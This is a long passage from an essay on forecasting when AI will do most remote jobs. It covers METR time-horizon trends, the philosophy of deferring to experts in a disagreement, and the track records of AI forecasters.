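On an exponential trend, every doubling of AI's time horizon takes the same time, while on a superexponential trend each doubling takes less time than the last. The main argument for expecting superexponential growth is that longer tasks may need few new skills. An AI that can plan a project of several weeks and recover from its mistakes may have most of the skills it needs for a project of several months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that people also fail at long tasks, so a horizon that compares AI with people, instead of with a fixed success rate, could grow faster than exponentially. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon on such a measure.

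A commenter on Todd's article replied that junior programmers can become good at tasks lasting several weeks without becoming as good as senior programmers at guiding a large project for years. METR's data don't strongly support either side. For models up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of the slowing needed to estimate where such a curve would level off.

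Ruth may not be able to tell from the data soon enough whether growth is exponential or faster. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Four doublings then take 12.4 months instead of the 14.4 on the exponential trend, and the scatter in the measurements could easily hide that difference. But after two years the horizon is about 55,000 hours instead of 4,000, and after three years it is infinite. In its August update, the AI Futures Project lists disagreement over whether growth is faster than exponential as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

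### Extrapolating boldly

Daniel Kokotajlo extrapolates trends further than most forecasters do. His method amounts to finding something that has grown steadily, deciding what value the claim requires, extending the trend line to that value, and taking the resulting date seriously even if it sounds extreme.

Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder, for example, started from his estimate that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from a twofold speed-up to a twentyfold one therefore means going from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects and who thought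 progress was slower.

This simple calculation avoids some of the problems with time horizons, since it is clearer what speed-up would count as an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues also anchored their full model to the companies' revenue, and horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave similar dates. That is some reassurance that the forecast doesn't depend on one chart, although the same three people made all the calculations.

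The best argument for bold forecasts is their recent record. The group estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered extreme, and most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. How silly a result sounds has no obvious connection with AI, so it is a weak reason to cut an extrapolation short.

But some bold forecasts overshot. The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed this out when GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, and the best score was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning would bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two that month. Both forecasts included acceleration beyond the measured trend. Forecasts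 that continued the slope since 2024 have done better, though that record covers less than three years.

### From test scores to jobs

METR itself gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job people do in eight-hour days. Its tasks come from a few fields, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite goals.

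Passing a test can also require less than doing the job. One of METR's *Notes* describes code changes by AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. If that proportion holds more widely, a model that passes 80% of the tests does acceptable work only about 40% of the time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

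OpenAI and Google have released data on how their models perform on real work inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons people infer from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, then at 3.6 months per doubling, performance on real work would lag the benchmark trend by about 18 months. Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

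His number probably overstates the gap between METR's tests and real work. The benchmark figure he uses is converted from Epoch's index, and if the conversion is too high by a factor of two, as Todd's was for Mythos Preview, the gap falls to a factor of about 16. He also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If one task in five were impossible at every length, no model could have an 80% horizon, however capable. Still, a factor of 16 is four doublings, and Ruth had not allowed for any.

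#### A gap that closed quickly

Assuming a large gap can also be a mistake. In his LEAP forecasts, Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and carry a million-dollar reward, by December 2027. He expected FrontierMath to take longer to master, and he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October, it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

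So the benchmark was better evidence about research mathematics than he had thought. It probably helped that AI can practise on problems whose solutions a computer can check, and that new proofs can be checked too. Much office work is harder to check, and it may take months to find out whether a business plan was any good. The maths case is therefore a strong reason to expect small gaps where results can be checked, but a weaker reason to expect them in the rest of Ruth's remote jobs.

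AI models also show signs of progress on work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful but rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing them. A year earlier, the rating was "clearly below the bar". Two ratings are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

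### How wide the interval should be

Ruth now redoes her forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2028, two years away. Her median doubling time is four months, with a 10% chance that it is below three and a 10% chance that it is above seven. At the median, the horizon doubles six times from 40 hours to about 2,600 hours. A doubling time of three months would give 2 more doublings, and one of seven months would give 2.6 fewer. She also allows 1.2 doublings either way, a factor of 2.3, for error in the starting figure. She treats the two errors as independent and combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 2.3 doublings upwards and 2.8 downwards. Her 80% interval therefore runs from about 360 hours to 13,000, or from nine weeks of one person's work to more than six years.

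To turn this into a probability for her claim, she has to say what horizon would be enough. If it is 2,000 hours, about a year of work, the chance of reaching it is around 56%. If it is 10,000 hours, the chance is 14%. Her original 60% corresponds to a threshold of about 1,700 hours, or ten months of work. She still thinks that ten months on METR's tasks would be enough, so she keeps 60% as her independent impression, but she recognizes that this guess now matters more than the slope of the line.

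Reasonable people can disagree widely about such intervals. In August Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, although they had built the model together. These questions help in deciding how wide one's own should be:

- How far ahead is the date? The difference between a 3.5-month and a seven-month doubling time is 1.7 doublings after one year and 3.4 after two.
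- How well do the tests measure today's best models? If the models have solved most of the hard tasks, allow at least a factor of two either way for the starting figure.
- Did the slope change during the period on the chart? If so, include a change of similar size in the forecast, in both directions.
- Will something that drives the trend run out before the date? Work out the forecast with and without it, and give each a probability instead of using the midpoint.
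- Could growth be superexponential? Extend the upper end of the interval further than the lower end.
- Did anyone choose the measure, or the years, because the line looked good? Try another measure and another starting year, and widen the interval to include the results.
- How far is the test from the work in the claim? Express the gap in doublings, give it an interval of its own, and include the possibility that it is close to zero.
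- How often have one's earlier intervals contained the answer? If 80% intervals have caught the result only half the time, they should be nearly twice as wide.

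## The arguments for and against deferring to experts

Ruth's independent impression is 60%, and most of the experts she has read think the chance is much lower. Philosophers who study disagreement usually start with easier cases than hers. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One becomes confident that each person owes $43, the other that each owes $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that both should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

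Few philosophers dispute this, but they disagree about why it is true and whether it also holds for questions that nobody can settle by calculation.

### Conciliatory, steadfast and total-evidence views

The two friends are epistemic peers, equally well informed about the bill and equally likely to get it right. On a conciliatory view, learning that a peer disagrees is a reason to move substantially towards her opinion. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, which gives a peer's conclusion as much weight as one's own. He argues that anyone who rejects this view could conclude that she is the better judge just by listing her disagreements with a peer and assuming that the peer made most of the mistakes.

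Christensen's argument depends on what forecasters believe before they disagree. Two equally good meteorologists are about to study the same data. If asked, each would say that in a disagreement, she and the other are equally likely to be the one who is wrong. They then forecast a 55% and a 45% chance of rain. Each now finds her own reasoning convincing, but she knew in advance that she would, so this gives her no new reason to think the other is the one who is wrong.

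Kelly (2006) defended a steadfast view, which allows people to keep their opinions in at least some disagreements with peers. He compared two worlds with the same evidence and arguments about some puzzle. Opinion happens to be evenly divided in one and unanimous in the other. A student who has studied all the arguments has the same grounds for her view in both worlds, so Kelly doubted that the number of people on each side should affect her confidence. Christensen replied that actual disagreement is evidence of a mistake, while merely possible disagreement is not. If 17 experts at mental arithmetic all got $45, someone who stuck confidently to $43 would be irrational, even if $43 happened to be correct.

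Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues for an intermediate position, the total evidence view, on which a person should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. In one of his arguments, the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but one peer arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. If they split the difference and settle on 80%, someone who holds the equal weight view seems bound to approve. Kelly thinks people can't make a badly supported belief reasonable just by sharing their conclusions with each other.

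He also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If 65% and 70% are both reasonable, two people who hold them have no need to compromise. METR's chart probably leaves room for more than one reasonable estimate. But a gap as wide as the one between Ruth's 60% and Pavel's 10% is evidence that at least one of the two opinions is unreasonable, a point Christensen makes about similar cases. Christensen once thought the case for conciliation was closely tied to there being a single correct response to the evidence, but he told the magazine 3:16 AM that he now considers the two issues largely separate.

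Ruth and the panel may not be peers. Most panellists know more than she does about machine learning or economics, but she has probably spent longer on METR's data than most of them.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a result that seems to rule out honest disagreement. Suppose Ruth and Pavel start with the same prior probabilities, receive possibly different information, and update by Bayes' rule. Ruth now gives an event A the probability q₁, and Pavel gives it q₂. If both figures are common knowledge between them, then q₁ = q₂. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each must know both figures, know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

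The proof starts with C, the strongest statement that is common knowledge between them. Ruth might have learnt various things compatible with C, and in each case she would give A the probability q₁, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. Her prior probability of A given C is an average over these cases, so it is also q₁. By the same reasoning, Pavel's is q₂. They have the same prior, so q₁ must equal q₂.

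People can agree in this sense without having shared what they know. Suppose Ruth and Pavel each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Both give a 50% chance that the coins match, and this can be common knowledge. Yet if they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match. An insider and an outsider who both give AGI a 30% chance could be in a similar position.

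AI forecasters don't meet Aumann's conditions. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), an essay on disagreement, takes as its basic case someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well-informed as oneself, with the same prior. Actual forecasters have different priors, some based on decades of growth in computing power and others on the slow spread of past technologies. The same evidence therefore leaves them with different probabilities, even if nobody has made a mistake. Their opinions aren't common knowledge either, because LEAP mostly publishes medians and the panellists don't know Ruth's opinion. Aumann also assumed that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, but much of the dispute over AI is about what the evidence implies.

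In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved that two people who share a prior, and who could each have learnt only finitely many things, will eventually agree if they just take turns stating their latest probabilities. Yet Sarma and colleagues observe that AI forecasters who work together often still disagree widely. So either their priors differ or somebody is reasoning imperfectly, but the theorem doesn't show whose reasoning is at fault.

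### Gregory Lewis's case for modesty

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues for more deference than most philosophers do. He thinks that on almost any question, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other peer. In practice, this means estimating what an idealised consensus of experts would be and believing it, regardless of how the arguments seem to them.

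His main argument is that two peers who disagree should adopt the estimate an impartial outsider would make. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his peer, is 40% confident. Oliver, the outsider, has never seen the tree. He knows both figures and has no reason to trust either person more, so his best estimate is 60%. Over thousands of such trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference than by favouring either person. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows about who is reliable, so he should move to 60% too. Adam's 80% already reflects his examination of the leaves, so if he moved back up from 60% because of them, he would be counting them twice.

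The case for deferring gets stronger with more people. If their errors are independent, the average of ten equally good estimates typically has an error about a third as large as that of a single estimate. When the others are better informed, Adam should move more than halfway toward their view, and perhaps all the way if his own information adds nothing to theirs.

Ruth might object that most of the panel has barely looked at the trend. Lewis would ask why her judgment is better than theirs. A poor forecasting record counts against the experts only if hers is better, and she may share their biases. Even if she can show that she is more reliable than the panel as a whole, another group, such as the specialist forecasters, may be more reliable than she is.

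He also suggests that people who think they have noticed something the experts missed should test this by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds. Until then, their own estimate should be a forecast of what the experts would think after hearing the argument. METR's chart is already public and many panellists must know it, so Ruth can't expect it to change their minds much. Her guess that ten months of work on METR's tasks would be enough for most remote jobs may be new to them, but it is also the weakest part of her argument.

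The main difficulty is finding the consensus. Lewis describes someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, one has to understand whether the question is about explosives or physics. Lewis and Habryka (2018) considered a similar problem in a public discussion. Superforecasters often beat specialists in the specialists' own field, and Habryka argued that this leaves a modest person stuck between two kinds of expert. Lewis answered that she should follow whichever group has the better record, but he admitted that people can choose whom to count as experts to get the answer they want.

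Lewis's own probabilities show how much judgement this takes. He gives the existence of God about 10%, although most people and most philosophers of religion believe in God. He largely discounts the public's belief because people don't form it independently, and the philosophers' because religious people may be more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are sensible, but each requires the kind of judgement that strong modesty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lewis accepts that some of this is unavoidable and maintains that deferring still works better than studying the question oneself. That is more plausible for the existence of God, where an amateur has little to add, than for a trend that Ruth has followed for two years.

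Waiting for experts also takes time. At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's time horizon more than triples in the six months between the panel's answers and the November chart. Lewis thinks such delays do harm, but less than following every mistaken enthusiasm would.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, published a well-known attack on modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He agrees that an amateur can't expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading on it, and the trades correct the price. But most institutions have no similar way of correcting errors. A visible error can last for years if the people who could fix it gain nothing by doing so, if those who know about it can't convince those who decide, or if everyone is stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave on their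 own.

One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was doing great damage by keeping money too tight. He sided with economists who had criticised the bank, and he thinks what happened after the bank changed its policy proved them right. Another is his wife's winter depression. The usual light boxes hadn't helped, so he put up far more lights than doctors recommend, and her symptoms improved.

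Nobody makes or loses much money on what a panellist says about 2050, so an error in that date could also last a long time. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one reason for trusting the panel, but it does not show that Ruth would do any better.

Yudkowsky also objects to modesty as a general policy. Cranks insist that the experts are wrong, so a modest person who disagrees with experts may worry that she is a crank. He compares this to worrying that one is dreaming. People who are dreaming usually can't tell that they are, but it doesn't follow that people who are awake can't tell that they're awake. He suspects that much of modesty's appeal comes from a fear of claiming more status than one has. He would rather people made many small bets and predictions and used the results to learn where their judgement is good.

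Lewis replies that bad incentives seldom make experts worse than outsiders. A drug company wants trials that favour its product, but favourable results are easier to get if the drug works. He also thinks that people with a reputation for being right against the consensus resemble venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. When such a person attacks a consensus, he thinks others should become less sure of it without switching sides. This claim depends on track records, so it could be false of a particular group. If the forecasters who extend trends have been right about AI more often than the consensus has, Lewis's principles favour listening to them.

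### Judging opponents without using the disputed reasoning

Ruth also has to decide how far to trust the people who disagree with her. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a rule he calls Independence. Under this rule, someone judging how reliable another person's opinion on a question is should not rely on the reasoning behind her own opinion on it. Without some such rule, a novice could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that they must be wrong because they disagree with her.

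People who follow AI trends often dismiss sceptics for ignoring the trends. This is partly a legitimate observation, since Ruth could check whether a panellist has ever looked at METR's chart. But ignoring the chart is a serious fault only if the chart is a good guide to when AI will do most remote jobs, and the two sides disagree about that. A sceptic could just as easily dismiss Ruth for ignoring how slowly earlier technologies spread.

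The rule still leaves Ruth plenty of evidence she can use. If one friend had said that each share of the bill was $450, more than the whole table owed, the other could have ignored him. He would be confident because he knows that such a common-sense check is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he could have said so before anyone saw the bill. In the same way, Ruth may consider how long someone has studied the question and whether his answers are consistent. For example, the panel's median forecasts for METR's time horizon are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. Without assuming anything about jobs, she can ask the panellists whether they meant to predict that slowdown.

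When Ruth assesses Pavel's judgement, she may also use whatever they both accept. Suppose the friend who says $45 agrees that each share is $42.87 before rounding up to the next dollar. Then it is fair to point out that $42.87 rounds up to $43, not $45. Ruth and Pavel roughly agree about AI that automates coding and AI research, but disagree about the step from there to nearly everything else. She can rely on the steps they agree on, but not on her own view of the step they dispute.

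Some people disagree with Ruth about far more than that, including what benchmarks measure, whether the companies are honest and what intelligence is. This leaves her less common ground on which to judge those people's reliability. Christensen suggests that she should give way to the extent that she has independent reason to think the other person equally likely to be right, so her reason to give way weakens as the disagreement widens. Otherwise, a conspiracy theorist who rejected everything she believes could oblige her to doubt all of it. But she usually still has some reason to give way, because she will usually know that her opponent is intelligent and honest and has heard the arguments.

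Repeated disagreement can also justify losing trust in someone. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are almost entirely wrong. One almanac's owner has excellent reason to trust its publisher. If a stranger's almanac contradicts hers about one fact, she should have serious doubts about that fact. But if the two almanacs disagree about all 17 facts they compare, she should conclude that the stranger's is bad and trust her own again. She can conclude this only because she already had special reason to trust her publisher. If most other people's almanacs agreed with the stranger's, she would have to suspect hers.

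#### Does the rule throw away good evidence?

Kelly's best-known objection concerns two peers, Right and Wrong. The evidence supports a probability of 20%. Right says 20%, but Wrong has misread the evidence and says 80%. If both must set their reasoning aside and meet at 50%, the original evidence seems to count for nothing, and Right has to move as far as Wrong does.

Christensen answers that conciliation is the correct response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. Wrong had misread the original evidence, which gave him another reason to change his mind, so his 50% is still unreasonable even though Right's is not. Likewise, the two peers who met at 80% responded correctly to each other, but that could not repair their earlier mistakes.

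Right and Wrong now seem to have the same evidence and the same probability, so it is odd to call only one of them reasonable. Christensen answers that evidence about a person's reliability matters in a special way to that person. Suppose someone takes a pill that has a 50% chance of impairing his algebra without his noticing. He should then distrust his answer to an algebra problem, while a bystander who solves the same problem can ignore the pill. Similarly, Right can check her reasoning against Wrong's opinion but not against her own. A third person who read the evidence correctly and then heard from both of them should end up somewhere below 50%, because Right's opinion would support the third person's.

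He also argues that every sensible view needs something like Independence. If two friends add a 20% tip to a $71.20 bill, split the total and round up, each owes $43, and nobody's opinion can change that. Someone who gave this calculation its full weight would never have reason to doubt it, even after a reliable friend got $45. Since people clearly should doubt their arithmetic then, they must be able to set the calculation aside at least partly.

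The objection has some force where the data are good, since Ruth would be foolish to set aside METR's measurements because a panellist hadn't seen them. It is much weaker when she moves from time horizons to predictions about jobs, because there she would be setting aside only a guess.

### Does conciliation undermine itself?

The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Brian Weatherson points out, and philosophers disagree about it. Lewis admits that only a minority of experts support views like his. So people who follow the equal weight view seem obliged to lose confidence in it.

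Elga answered in a 2010 paper by exempting the view from its own advice. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, finds this unconvincing, because philosophers arrive at theories of disagreement by the same fallible methods as their other theories. He thinks people can instead doubt the theory and still follow it. He imagines a student who believes modestly. Some older students persuade her that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence of their fallibility. She now thinks her modest beliefs are probably irrational by this standard, but she still knows that people who ignore their fallibility make more mistakes, so she has no reason to stop being modest.

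Christensen rejects one possible explanation of this, that she cares more about accuracy than about rationality, because philosophers also disagree about what makes a probability accurate. If inaccuracy is the distance between the probability and the truth, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should expect an inaccuracy of 0.48 from saying 60%, and only 0.40 from saying 100%. Yet 60% is clearly the reasonable answer, whatever she thinks about measures of accuracy. People can respond well to evidence, including evidence that they make mistakes, without first settling on a theory of how to do so. This seems right, and it means Ruth doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree before she takes the panel seriously.

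### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

Conciliation is of little use to someone who can't tell which experts to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), and described five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two rival experts:

- The arguments they give. A layperson may be unable to assess these directly, but she can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections while the other keeps avoiding them.
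- How many other experts agree with each side.
- What people who are qualified to judge experts think of them, including through degrees and professional appointments.
- Their interests and biases.
- Their past records.

The first test can mislead because a quick and confident debater may simply have had more practice. Goldman's most useful point is that more experts agreeing doesn't always mean more evidence. Suppose a guru has followers who would believe whatever he said. Once Ruth knows the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement gives her no further evidence. Given what the others have said, another expert's agreement adds evidence only if he would have been more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. He needn't have worked alone, but he must have been able to notice if the others were wrong.

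Goldman argues that laypeople can use experts' track records because some claims they can't check at first become checkable with time. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can go outside on the day and look. METR's future measurements are the closest equivalent in Ruth's subject. They will show who predicted the time horizon well, but not who is right about remote jobs.

### Deference as a way of deciding

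Many accounts of deference require copying the expert's probabilities, so if she says 70%, anyone who defers to her should say 70% too. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst et al., 2021) shows that this fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose Ruth wants to copy whoever is the best forecaster, and Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that he is. If Ruth assumes that Bob is the best and copies all his probabilities, she has to give only an 80% chance to his being the best, even though she has just assumed it.

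They propose a weaker condition called total trust. For any quantity, if Ruth learns that the expert's estimate is at least some value, her own estimate should be at least that value too. When there are finitely many possibilities, this is equivalent to preferring, in every decision she might face, to act on the expert's probabilities instead of her own, while keeping her own goals. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's probabilities to be at least as accurate as hers on any scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest reporting.

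Ruth has to make this comparison before she knows the panel's forecast, because any figure other than her own 60% will look less accurate to her. She should ask whose probability she would want to bet with if she knew only how she and the panel had each made their forecasts. Christensen's meteorologists could answer the same question before they saw the data.

She might bet on her own figure for METR's next measurement, but on an economist's for how quickly firms will replace staff and a company researcher's for how much computing power the next training run will use. So she can defer to the panel on one step of her claim without adopting the panel's date for AGI.

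### When the experts are split

The experts are divided. Most of those discussed so far disagree with Ruth, but Lifland and colleagues are much closer to Ruth's view than to the panel's.

Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer in such cases. If economists who have spent their careers on a question remain divided, an amateur who sides with one camp after a few months of study barely changes the balance, even if you are that amateur. This is a good argument against certainty, but Ruth can't get a specific probability from it. She can't treat "little confidence" as 50%, because giving a 50% chance to arrival by 2028 and a 50% chance to arrival by 2060 would rule out every year in between. She needs to spread her probability across dates in a way that gives each camp some weight, and she can't get those weights from the equal weight view unless the camps are peers.

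The total evidence view leaves more room for her own judgement. If expert opinions roughly balance, they give her reason to be less certain, but the original evidence can still justify leaning one way. Kelly's argument works for the time horizon, where that evidence consists of measurements. It works less well for the last step of her claim, because the evidence there is thin and each camp has already looked at it.

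Yudkowsky's case for trusting oneself becomes easier to accept, since Ruth can side with some experts, as he did over the Bank of Japan, without claiming to know better than all of them. She still needs a reason for choosing those experts, and under Independence it can't be that they agree with her. The rule matters most in practice when someone has allies among the experts, because it is easy to mistake an expert's agreement with you for a sign of the expert's good judgement.

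Goldman designed his tests for cases where experts disagree. Counting experts helps less when there are some on both sides, so Ruth has to rely more on their track records, their interests and how well they answer each other's arguments. Dorst's question about whether she would hand over her bets still applies, although she may find that she would not trust either camp with all of them.

A split among experts can change her estimate a lot. Earlier, the panel's disagreement lowered it to 30% by cutting the chance that her argument was sound to one in three. Suppose she now learns that several specialist forecasters accept a similar argument, and that their agreement is three times as likely if the argument is sound as if it has a serious gap. Her confidence in the argument rises to 60% and her estimate to 46%. But these specialists read one another closely, which makes their agreement weaker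 evidence. If it is only one and a half times as likely when the argument is sound, her estimate rises to 36%.

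## Judging the experts: records, access and incentives

Past forecasts are the best place for Ruth to start when choosing between experts, because she and Pavel can both accept the result of a resolved question, whatever they think about AGI. Several groups have made dated forecasts about AI, but they answered different questions in different years, so nobody can rank them all on one scale.

### The tournament of 2022

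In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve.

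Three of these concerned tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard first reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

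| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models would improve over the same three years. If they count as one result, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1, which is good evidence for the experts, though luck could still plausibly explain the difference.

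Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the climate questions suggest why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and in AI the higher forecasts happened to be more accurate. So the experts' better record on AI may partly reflect the optimism that specialists often have about their own subject.

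Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. The second was hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. This result supports Ruth's habit of starting from the trend, at least over two or three years. It is weak evidence about her inference from time horizons to jobs, because there was no trend to extend there.

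### Panels and surveys since 2024

LEAP, the panel that Ruth consulted, began in 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts and the public. The panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Some of the superforecasters were in the most accurate 2% of an earlier geopolitical forecasting tournament, and the others earned their title from Good Judgment, a forecasting company.

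The panel's early forecasts of benchmark scores were much too low. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most panellists', and AI passed it a year early. In LEAP's fourth wave (20 November to 20 December 2025), panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

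A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that none of those models had solved. The objection is a fair reason not to read too much into one score. With five successes in 15 attempts, a 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Even the low end is slightly above what the median expert forecast for a year later, so the 2026 forecast still looks too low. The 2030 forecast may turn out to be less wrong than it first appeared.

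AI researchers made a bigger mistake about mathematics. Todd describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

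A median forecast that is 28 years too late doesn't show how surprised the forecaster should be. If a researcher thought AI had the same chance of succeeding each year until it did, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. Almost everybody failed to predict this success. Even Todd, who was much more interested in AI trends than the typical researcher, gave it a similar chance, 7%, by December 2027.

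### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting benchmarks. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began collecting forecasts for 2025. It recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

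| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch considers most of these forecasts close, except the one for Cybench. That is a little generous to the OSWorld forecast, since Epoch raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its assessment. In log-odds, the group was 0.57 too low on OSWorld, 1.03 too low on Cybench and 0.55 too high on SWE-bench Verified. These errors are sizeable for a single year, but they are not all in the same direction.

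Some of the AI Digest's respondents also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates them from the people who answered earlier. o3's FrontierMath score of 24% already exceeded the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, and the later respondents gave much higher forecasts. But LEAP's panellists knew about o3 too, and most of them expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025.

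Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so these results give Ruth no reason to favour people with early dates for AGI. Epoch points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, are an example, and so are Ruth and Pavel. A good record of predicting benchmark scores can't settle that kind of disagreement.

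Expecting too little progress is also different from being too sure of a forecast. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies AI security, asked readers of his website to make forecasts about AI and found that most of them were overconfident. Someone whose intervals are too narrow will keep being surprised even if her medians are neither too high nor too low, so moving all her dates earlier won't fix the problem.

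#### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, which makes it easier to grade than most bold scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had companies reaching $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the increase took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace.

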